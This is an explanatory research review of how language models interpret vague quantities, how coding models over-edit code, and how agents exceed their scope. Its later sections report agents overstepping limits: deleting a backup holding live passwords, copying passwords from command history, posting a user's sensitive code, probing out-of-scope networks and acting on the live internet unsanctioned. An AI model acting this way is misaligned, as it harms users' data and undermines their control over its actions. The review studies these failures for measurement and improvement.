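People also give modifiers less effect near the end of a scale. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants included students, physicians and science writers. It found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so adding it moves a word that stands for 70% to about 85%, but moves one that stands for 90% only to about 95%. Haiku's small steps near the ceiling resemble this pattern, although the rule concerns probability words, not requests for change.

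The averages in those 20 studies mostly varied little between groups. The main exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. A word's meaning also depends on the subject. In figures Newstead reported in 1988, "frequently" meant about 70% for how often people judged Miss Sweden attractive and about 30% for airplane crashes. So a model is not necessarily wrong if it assigns one amount to "slightly" at 10% and another at 75%.

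### Larger models and probability words

No published study appears to have repeated Tabach's task on a larger model. The broadest comparison of models with people, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), used probability words instead. It had 19 models give eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models put the words in the same order as people did, but generally gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. An earlier, smaller comparison, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some probability words but not on others.

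Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model is consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fits, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stands for. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the original number by 15 points on average. The larger Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, missed by 6.0 and 6.6, and the best model, GPT-5.5, missed by 4.5. Answering 50 every time would miss by 25. Larger models might therefore separate Tabach's ten words better than Haiku did, but this test does not show whether the current value would influence them less.

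Prompting the models to explain their answers made most of them more self-consistent, but the upward shift remained and the models differed more from one another. A model may therefore assign a consistent amount to a word and still differ from its user on what the word means.

### A similar experiment with colours

Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues (2026), in *ColorRef*, came closest to a replication. They gave a model a colour as three coordinates and asked for a change such as "make it somewhat more red", then measured how far the colour moved in the requested direction. These are the median movements of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, over twelve starting colours:

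| Requested change | "a little" | "somewhat" | "much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 2.9 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Darker | 4.0 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| More red | 1.1 | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| More green | 1.3 | 6.6 | 30.0 |
| More yellow | 4.5 | 7.4 | 54.3 |
| More blue | 4.9 | 10.1 | 48.1 |

The words are in the right order in every row, but the steps between them are very uneven. For red, "much" moves the colour about fifteen times as far as "somewhat", so a user who wants a change of 24 units has no suitable word. In 54 of 72 responses to "much", Qwen chose a colour clearly outside the range a screen can display, whereas Haiku mostly did not act on strong words when near its ceiling. When the request gave an exact number of units, or asked for no change, Qwen complied in all but one of 312 cases.

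A second model, Gemma 4 12B, showed the same pattern with different amounts. In a larger set of 32 colours, "a little more red" moved Gemma's colours by about 5 units and Qwen's by about 1. The experiment supports two of Tabach's findings, that models keep vague words in roughly the right order but don't space them sensibly, and that exact numbers mostly avoid the problem. It did not examine how the starting value affects models' interpretation of these words.

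Loyola and colleagues, unlike Tabach, also tried several requests in a row. In a pilot with Qwen, a program that had the target colour sent up to five requests for changes and stopped once the colour was within 5 units of the target. If the model overshot, the program requested the opposite change. With plain directions such as "more red", the model reached 148 of 200 targets, and the program reversed direction 174 times. When the program selected "a little", "somewhat" or "much" based on how far the model had previously moved the colour in response to each, the model reached 192 targets. With exact numbers, it reached all 200.

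This pilot used vague amounts over a series of steps, but the overall target was exact and the program measured the remaining distance before every request. A user who asks for "a small clean-up" gives no exact target. The eight failures with well-chosen words are closer to drift, because in each one the colour had moved too far along coordinates that nobody had asked to change. The program corrected only the requested coordinate, so these side effects stayed in the result.

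### "A few" and "many"

The everyday words closest to a limit on the number of files are quantifiers such as "a few". In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) tested 240 people and five models across six languages. They showed them pictures of 100 black squares and white circles and asked whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" of the objects were squares. The two models trained to reason at length, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, put the words in broadly the same order as people did but used them for different amounts. The middle half of people's uses of "many" ran from 40% to 80% of the objects, while for these models it ran from 30% to 50%. These two models' use of "a few" differed significantly from people's in all six languages. The other three models came closer to people on "a few" than on the remaining words, and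 one of them, GPT-4o, often used "most" for less than half of the objects.

*Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* (2024) found a similar weakness in text. Models tended to match people's judgements on exact phrases such as "more than half" but did poorly on "many" and "few".

An agent given a vague limit has to choose an amount to fit a word. Choosing a word to fit an amount is the reverse task, and a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 human ratings of statements such as "There are a few birds in the image", for photographs showing from 2 to 100 objects. As the number of objects rose, people rated "a few" lower and "many" higher. Two of the five models tested followed much the same pattern when asked about the amount, but not when simply asked to describe the image. Results also changed with the testing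 method, and Wong and colleagues suggest that judging vague quantifiers and producing them rely on different processes. A model that describes six changed files as "a few" might therefore change some other number when a user asks it to change a few.

### "Brief" and "minimal"

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with versions that asked for brief answers. Large models cut their median answer by 60%, from 197 tokens (word pieces) to 78, while small models given the same instructions cut theirs by only 15%. However, at least one of these prompts set a numerical limit, "ONE sentence", rather than a vague one. The result shows that models differ in how far they shorten an answer on request, but not what length counts as brief for them.

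When a goal is given, "minimal", unlike "small", means the least that will achieve it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used this definition to test whether models make minimal changes. They asked seven models to predict, for example, whether a house would sell for more than \$1.5 million, given its area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. Each model then had to change the description so that its own prediction would be reversed. The researchers had each model's prediction for every possible description, so they could find the smallest change that would work.

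When Mayne and colleagues gave no instruction about size, the models made far larger changes than needed. To push a house above the threshold, the reasoning model o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In a similar task about people's incomes, this request lowered the average share of changes that reversed the prediction from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, it raised the proportion of exactly minimal answers from about 3% to 15%.

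The word clearly had an effect, but the prompt also explained how to measure the size of a change, so this was not a test of a vague limit. Changes also could not accumulate, because each model could make only one edit. An agent can usually try again, so if its first edit is too small to work, it may add another and then another, each of them modest.

Some limits restrict the kind of change rather than its amount. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a test in which models were told to make only grammar edits to human-written essays. They still changed the meaning significantly, even though "only grammar" is a much clearer limit than "small".

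## Do coding models keep their changes minimal?

In code, unlike most kinds of work, researchers can know how small a sufficient change could have been. If they break a working program in one place, the smallest repair is to undo the damage, and they can measure how much more than that a model changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) did this with single functions. Each model answered each request once, so the results cover the size of one edit, not how changes accumulate over several steps.

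### Bugs with a known smallest repair

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python problems from an existing benchmark, each with a correct solution and a set of tests. They planted one or two small bugs in each solution, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or by ending a range one item too late. They kept a problem only if the damaged function failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the repairs change a single token (here, one word, number or symbol), and no repair changes more than two lines.

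Write $C$ for the corrupted function, $G$ for the original and $M$ for the model's version. The distance $d(X, Y)$ is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is the size of the model's change minus the size of the necessary one:

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

Suppose the corrupted function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The smallest repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model corrects the token but also replaces nine others and adds 50 tokens of checks, so its version has 150 tokens and differs by 60 edits. Its distance is 60/150, or 0.40, which exceeds the smallest repair's by 0.39. A second measure, added cognitive complexity, counts the extra branches and nesting a reader has to follow. If the new checks are two separate "if" statements, they add 2.

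Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote them. In about 95% of the pairs where a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had less excess. But high excess is not always a fault. In a separate check of 100 working repairs with high excess, a reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and couldn't clearly classify the other four.

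### Which models change too much

Results on the same 400 bugs varied widely between models. The table shows results for some of the reasoning models, first with a plain request and then with an added instruction to preserve the original code. Excess is the average over repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, told to preserve | Excess, told to preserve |
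|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

In one case, the bug needed only a one-line correction to a boundary. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60 to check the input, convert data types and handle missing values. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests.

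Models can over-edit even when they fix the bug. Among the bug types that Zhu and colleagues list as most prone to over-editing, bugs in slice bounds, where the code takes one item too many or too few from a list, had both the highest pass rate and the largest excess. Of 530 working repairs with very high excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task in a new way instead of patching the code. About a third changed what the function returned or its side effects, which a user who asked for a bug fix might not notice until later. More reasoning helped some models but not others. In one family of models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the 32-billion model had more excess than the 14-billion one.

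### Asking for a smaller change

The plain request ended "Fix and complete my function." The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The added clause sets no numerical limit, but it lowered the excess in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The pass rate also rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller changes were not generally less correct.

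Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B. This is a direct comparison between a limit in words and a limit in numbers:

| Instruction | Passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

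The number worked best, but "smallest possible" worked almost as well. Both wordings suit a task where a smallest repair exists and the tests define success. "A small clean-up" has no such endpoint, so this result may not apply to it.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures precision, which is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model corrects both but edits eight lines, its precision is about 25%. Without an instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points. With the instruction, no model exceeded 72% precision on single-line bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76% of the time, but its precision was only 40%. On a harder set with longer bugs, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% precision, and GPT-5.5 reached 61%.

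The evidence is weaker for agents that work on whole projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. Systems explicitly instructed to keep their patches (sets of changes to a program) minimal produced patches 209% larger than the developers' own, compared with 191% for systems without that instruction. This doesn't show that the instruction is useless, because the systems also differ in their models and tools, and their builders may have added the instruction because the patches were too large. Unlike the study by Zhu and colleagues, this one didn't test the same system with and without the instruction.

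### What training rewards

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. If the score depends only on tests, the model isn't penalized for rewriting working code. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) reports that during such training, repairs became more accurate but over-editing grew steadily worse. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that such training also leads models to "fix" nonexistent bugs in correct programs. With a reward for precise edits, models left correct code alone about half the time, up from roughly a third. Edit precision rose by 24 to 29 points, and the pass rate did not fall.

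Zhu and colleagues compared ways of teaching a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal repairs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the smallest repair. In reinforcement learning, it generated 16 repairs for each broken program, and each one that passed the tests received

$$r = 0.1 - E,$$

while a failed repair received −0.2. The repair in the earlier example, with an excess of 0.39, would score −0.29, which is worse than a failure.

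The fine-tuned model passed 93% of tasks on the kinds of bug it had trained on, with almost no excess editing, but only 46% on new kinds. The model trained by reinforcement learning passed 80% on the kinds it had trained on and 78% on new kinds, where its excess was 0.050. Fine-tuning also damaged general coding ability, lowering the score on a separate benchmark from 32.6% to 17.7%, while reinforcement learning left it at 33.2%. The reward for small edits was essential, because reinforcement learning on correctness alone gave an excess of 0.189.

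The preference also carried over to real bugs in Java, which the training did not include. Excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 with little change in the pass rate, although this small model fixed only about 7% of the bugs. The training covered only one edit at a time, so a model could learn to keep each edit small and still make too many.

### Tracing a patch back to the steps that wrote it

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 runs in which agents working on real projects read files, tried things out and edited repeatedly before submitting a patch. The runs came from 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Every run used GitHub's Copilot CLI as the harness and ended in a patch that passed the task's tests. Most runs came from SWE-bench Verified, and 932 came from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five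 programming languages. The study did not test an instruction to keep changes small.

The method replays each trajectory and records which step last wrote each line. It divides the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removes one block at a time and runs the tests again. If the tests fail, that block was necessary.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bug in which a date-reading function crashes on empty text. The agent adds an input type check and a line that logs debugging information, then writes the real fix, and finally renames a variable. A test fails only when the real fix is removed, so only one of the four blocks is needed. The replay shows that the agent added the type check and the logging line while it was still investigating, and renamed the variable in a later revision.

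The method suits real projects better than measuring the distance from a known repair, because it doesn't need a single correct answer to compare with. It can give the wrong result when blocks depend on each other. If two checks each prevent the same crash, the tests still pass when either one is removed, so both appear unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

### Tests, documentation and code

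On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But this comparison includes the agents' tests and leaves out the developers', which the benchmark stores separately. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. Test files made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments or formatting 5%. On DeepSWE, where the tasks add features, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%.

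Tests that agents write almost always count as "extra" because SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading a patch, so removing the agent's tests rarely changes the result. The 61% therefore describes what agents add and is not evidence that the tests were useless. To check whether the tests were useful, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. About 5% of the planted bugs were caught by the agents' tests but missed by the benchmark's.

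On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in agents' patches were needed, compared with 86.4% in developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. The amount could differ widely between models that solved a similar share of tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the average share of needed blocks was about the same for agents (79.7%) and developers (78.5%), and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

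### When is a larger patch a fault?

The comparison with developers depends on how one decides that a block is needed. The tests alone marked a third of all the developers' code blocks as unneeded, which suggests that they miss behaviour developers care about. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write scripts to compare how the program behaves with and without each of these blocks. Depending on how they used the results, agents came out ahead of developers or behind them:

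| A block is needed if removing it... | Needed code, agents | Needed code, developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes the tests fail, or makes the program behave less like the developer's version | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes the tests fail, or changes the program's behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The second rule favours developers because it automatically counts any block of theirs that affects the measured behaviour as needed. The third is too generous to anyone who adds unrequested features. The finding that 11 models beat developers is real, but it depends on which rule is used, and under the second rule none of the 11 does.

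Of the agents' blocks that the tests did not need and the researchers could check, about 45% changed behaviour in a way the developer's version did not. These are the clearest faults for a user who asked for a minimal fix. They may be sensible additions, such as handling an unusual input, but the user did not ask for them and has to review them. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 blocks for people to judge but have not yet collected the judgements, so it is unknown how often a reviewer would want such code removed.

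The case against large edits is stronger in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, because the original function already worked and the repair was tiny. Even there, the request to "fix and complete" a function is some justification for adding to it. Whether a new test is excessive depends on the user. Many projects expect one with every bug fix, but a user who wants a one-line correction before a release may not want another file to review. "Minimal" could mean the fewest changed lines or the least new behaviour, and a patch with a short fix and a long test satisfies only the second.

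### Does the extra code build up?

Goel and colleagues found that little of the unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified was left over from abandoned experiments or added while an agent kept improving a fix that already worked. A language model labelled the purpose of most of the steps that wrote part of the final patch, and a second model agreed with 84% of a sample of its labels. Steps that wrote the fix itself produced 83% of the unneeded code blocks, later revisions produced 11%, and investigation produced 4% (154 of 3,987). Code from revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first fix (29% compared with 25%).

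Most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's own tests first passed. In 3,031 graded runs where the agent kept editing afterwards, the number of code blocks rose only from 7,269 to 7,419. The later edits more often added tests, documentation or configuration, or cancelled each other out. The fixes seem to have been somewhat too large when the agent first wrote them, rather than growing through many rounds of acceptable changes.

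However, these results can't rule out incremental drift. The study sorts each block of code by the purpose of the last step that wrote it and does not plot the total against the number of steps, so a fix that grew over ten edits would look the same as one written all at once. SWE-bench patches also had little room for build-up, because more than half had a single block. On DeepSWE, where patches had about six times as many blocks, revisions accounted for 22% of the unneeded code, twice the share on SWE-bench. Unlike the clean-up, where the agent can always find another file to tidy, a bug fix has a natural end when the tests pass.

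An agent that reviews its whole patch can remove some of the excess. Goel and colleagues showed models their full patches and asked them to justify or drop each part. About two thirds of the code blocks the models dropped were unneeded, by the second rule in the table, but they dropped only 36% of all the unneeded blocks. A program that removed blocks whenever the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed without them caught 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed.

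### Repeated attempts and growing projects

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* let models revise their code up to three times, and in some runs showed them the test results and error messages. The extra attempts raised the pass rate, but precision stayed level or fell. The models tended to respond to a failed test with another broad rewrite instead of a narrower repair. Claude Code had the highest precision of the agents tested, at about 50%.

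Luo and colleagues found a similar association among the 28 systems they studied. Patches from systems that revise their work repeatedly were on average 406% larger than the developers' patches, compared with 96% for the other systems. A few systems that left large test and debugging scripts in their patches inflate these averages, and the systems also differed in other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison that revising made the patches larger.

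The clearest evidence that redundant code builds up over successive tasks comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which had agents write a program and then extend it through three to eight stages. One program began as a search tool for Python files and later had to support other languages and more complex searches. At each stage the agent received the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of runs, by an average of 1.4 percentage points per stage. In 473 GitHub projects, the median rise between sampled versions was 0.2 points.

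Some growth was unavoidable because every stage asked for something new, but new features alone need not raise the measure, which is a share of the code rather than its length. Orlanski and colleagues also tested an instruction that listed wasteful habits to avoid. It limits quality rather than amount, but the test comes close to combining a vague limit with a long series of steps. Three GPT models given this instruction wrote 28% to 36% less redundant code. The code still got worse from the first stage to the last for two of them, and improved only for GPT-5.4.

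## Do agents do more than asked when the scope is left unstated?

A user who asks for "a small clean-up" often doesn't say which files the agent may touch. Scope is easier to test than the amount of change, because researchers can list forbidden actions in advance and search the agent's trajectory for them. In several studies from 2026, agents did more than asked even when the request was harmless. Stating the scope seems to reduce this, but it isn't clear by how much.

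### A folder with one file that matters

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looked like an outdated backup but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products destroyed the passwords, and one of them, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

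Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a place that the scenario marks as sensitive. Merely planning to delete a file doesn't count. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to deploy a service to a test server. The agent searches the command history for a database password, copies it into a settings file and deploys the service. The task succeeds, but the search and the copying are both overeager. This classification depends heavily on what the researchers decide each request implicitly authorises. They then write rules, called traps, that detect particular actions outside those limits.

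The benchmark began as 101 scenarios in 24 categories. A program made five variants of each by changing the wording, the files, the traps and how clearly the text marks the boundary. Each variant also had to pass a test with three scripted agents: cautious, moderate and overeager. If $T_c$, $T_m$ and $T_o$ are the sets of traps they trigger, the scenario qualifies only if

$$T_c \subseteq T_m \subseteq T_o \quad\text{and}\quad T_c \neq T_o.$$

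For example, in a scenario involving an unfamiliar folder, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate one also deletes an old database script, which triggers one trap, and the overeager one deletes two whole subfolders and triggers two. The test ensures that less cautious scripts trigger more traps, but it filtered out no candidates. The researchers rejected five of the 505 candidates, all of them duplicates.

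A program applies the traps to a record of each run. To check it, two people relabelled 50 runs, and their labels supported 19 of the 25 that the program had flagged. All six false alarms came from the category for timing-dependent bugs, where the trap could fire on an empty record. In one repeat of the benchmark with Claude Code, that category produced 11 of the 62 flagged runs, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

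### Removing the statement of scope

Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request for each of 76 hand-picked scenarios. One includes a "Scope of consent" block that spells out what the agent may do, and the other is identical but without the block. In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, each scenario has only one version, which states the scope explicitly, hints at it in the project's README file, or leaves it out. The table shows the share of overeager runs in Claude Code.

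| Scenarios | Model | Scope stated | Hint only | Scope unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76, paired | GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | | 17.1% |
| 76, paired | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | | 21.1% |
| 76, paired | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | | 15.8% |
| 500, unpaired | GLM-4.6 | 11.8% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| 500, unpaired | MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.1% | 12.2% | 13.2% |

Removing the scope statement raised the number of overeager runs by GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from none to 13 of 76. The increase was statistically significant for all three models. On the full benchmark, the gap shrinks to about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues treat the larger increase as an upper bound because they chose the 76 scenarios by hand and varied nothing else in them. The paired result is also unstable, since MiniMax's overeager rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1% with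 a different random seed.

Stating the scope probably helps, since all five comparisons point the same way. But even when the scope was stated explicitly, agents overstepped in 10% to 12% of the full benchmark's scenarios. In one of these, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running GLM-4.6, deleted a whole folder as temporary leftovers, including a file marked "do not delete".

### Matching the words or understanding them

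Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given an explicit scope "stops inferring boundaries and starts pattern-matching declaration text". They are right that a benchmark can't measure whether agents infer a boundary if the prompt already describes it. But the experiment doesn't show that agents match the text without understanding it, because an agent that understood the declaration and obeyed it would produce the same figures. A human assistant might produce them too, since a person could well delete a file called `.env.old` unless told to keep it.

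To help separate the two explanations, the researchers could run another control that keeps the block's heading and layout but describes a different folder. If overstepping still fell, the agents would be reacting to the presence of a declaration rather than its content. This matters to users because an agent that only matches text may protect only the listed files.

Evidence from penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) also suggests that a stated scope has a limited effect. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes people doing this work with language models. One participant asked for a connectivity test on two authorised internal networks. The model also found and tested another network outside the stated scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) runs each security task once without a stated scope and once with one. The first run shows whether the agent can do the task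 at all, since an agent that fails under a stated scope may have been confused or incapable rather than obedient. Models of nearly equal ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the scope.

People sometimes leave a prohibition unstated because it seems unnecessary. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, and nobody had specifically told them not to use their internet access this way. AISI lists the missing instruction as one of several causes, along with a hard task and faulty prompts, so the incident can't show that a prohibition would have been enough.

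### Products that ask and products that do not

Qu and colleagues also compared four products running the same three models on the full benchmark. They describe OpenHands as asking before continuing and the other three as permissive.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 11.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
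| GLM-4.6 | 12.8% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 4.5% |

OpenHands completed about 75% of tasks, slightly more than the others, so it did not stay in bounds by doing less work. Overstepping rates also don't measure severity. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about twice as often as GLM-4.6 but triggered fewer critical traps (14 versus 39).

The experiment doesn't show whether OpenHands' low rates come from a tendency to ask. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts for the test, so agents could delete files without approval, though they could still choose to stop and ask a question. The products also differ in their system prompts, tools and time limits, any of which could affect the rates.

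In a second study, *SNARE*, the same seven researchers (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran four products with five models and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The ranking reversed, with OpenHands now averaging highest at 36.2% and the others ranging from 11.2% to 16.1%. The main change was probably in what counts as overeager. *SNARE* also flags any run that adds or deletes a file, even if the user would have accepted the change. A product that leaves working files behind would score badly under this rule without doing anything a user would mind.

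*SNARE* also steers its runs towards the kinds of scenario that most often make a product overstep, and adds pressure to the requests. One added phrase, "Feel free to clean up anything else", makes a later deletion hard to call unauthorised. Its 19.51% is a second estimate of how often researchers can provoke overstepping, but it doesn't confirm the first study's rates.

### A benchmark drawn from real cases

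In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of work, including email, travel, shopping and health care. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, turned each into a task and created 242 variations, for 286 tasks in total. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions exceed it. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, which the user had not authorized.

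The test environment does not block the forbidden action, so staying within bounds depends on the agent. It also keeps running after the agent has met the completion criteria, so the agent can go on to do unrequested work. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers where the boundary is.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 trajectories. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the trajectories. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The three harnesses' average rates differed by less than two percentage points, far less than those of the products in the studies by Qu and colleagues.

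A language model checked each trajectory against a written list of forbidden actions, and it agreed with a human judge on 97 of 100. Some cases were still borderline. In one, a user asked an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city and ticket type. The human judge thought this went beyond "dates", but the model didn't.

Across the 24 configurations, the correlation between task completion and overstepping was zero. But 19 of the 24 completed at least 93% of tasks, so there was little variation that could reveal a link. Cao and colleagues tested models that completed between 27% and 92% of tasks, and they did find a link. Their weakest models rarely crossed a boundary, while the strongest crossed one in roughly half of runs. The two results are compatible, because a model that can barely do the task has few chances to overstep, while further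 skill may make little difference among competent models. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since for 86% of the tasks they analysed, Cao and colleagues observed at least one run that succeeded within bounds.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning can help a model notice a boundary or justify crossing one, but the experiment doesn't show whether either happened.

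Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The researchers did not assign agents to ask, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks prompted questions. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs that included a question, the agent first asked only after it had taken a forbidden action.

### Fourteen sources of pressure

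Zhang and colleagues label each task with one of fourteen triggers, which are the circumstances that lead the agent to cross the boundary. Five come from the user's instructions or settings and nine from the surroundings.

| Trigger | Source | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | User | The instruction leaves its extent, contents or stopping point unclear |
| Ambiguous wording | User | A phrase has two workable readings, and the user meant only one |
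| Lingering instruction | User | An expired order still seems to apply |
| Unranked goals | User | Goals conflict, and the user hasn't said which comes first |
| Conflicting permissions | User | A standing setting and a current request require different things |
| Information from other sessions | Surroundings | The agent acts on earlier information instead of checking the present situation |
| Too much input | Surroundings | A detail that defines the boundary gets lost in a large collection |
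| Adjacent item | Surroundings | Something similar or urgent sits just outside the task |
| Inconvenient rules | Surroundings | The permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut |
| Changed technology | Surroundings | Documents or habits describe how a system used to work |
| Changed social setting | Surroundings | The instruction is the same, but an unwritten norm now applies |
| Persuasion | Surroundings | Someone without authority makes the action sound reasonable |
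| Malicious command | Surroundings | Planted text orders the forbidden action |
| Forged authority | Surroundings | A fake policy or approval seems to widen the scope |

Vague scope most closely describes the clean-up request, because "a small clean-up" leaves open how much to change, which files to include and when to stop.

The trigger about other sessions involves information building up, rather than changes. Suppose an agent learned last month, while working on another project, that the user's team had abandoned a software library. During today's clean-up, it remembers this and deletes the library's files without checking whether the current project still needs them. The agent's memory grew over many sessions, but it overstepped in a single action. This differs from a lingering instruction because nobody ever told the agent to remove the library.

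Zhang and colleagues do not report a rate for each trigger, so we can't tell from their results whether vague scope leads to more overstepping than, for example, an inconvenient rule. They do compare the ordinary triggers with the two that use malicious text. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often with the ordinary triggers (23.5%) than with the malicious ones (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, whereas a similar file next to the one the user mentioned doesn't look like an attack. Agents were not clearly more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm. They overstepped 17.9% of the time in those tasks and 20.8% of the time in matched tasks without such harm.

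### Why these are not rates in ordinary use

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Their evidence doesn't support this for ordinary users, because they started from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, built a temptation into every task, and included malicious text in 118 of the 286 tasks.

Let $q$ be the share of ordinary tasks that contain a comparable temptation, $r$ the rate of overstepping on those tasks and $r_0$ the rate on all others. The overall rate is then

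$$q\,r + (1 - q)\,r_0.$$

The benchmark estimates only $r$, and none of these studies measures $q$, the share of tasks that contain a temptation. If $r$ is 19.2% and $r_0$ is zero, the overall rate is about 0.2% when $q$ is 1% and 3.8% when $q$ is 20%.

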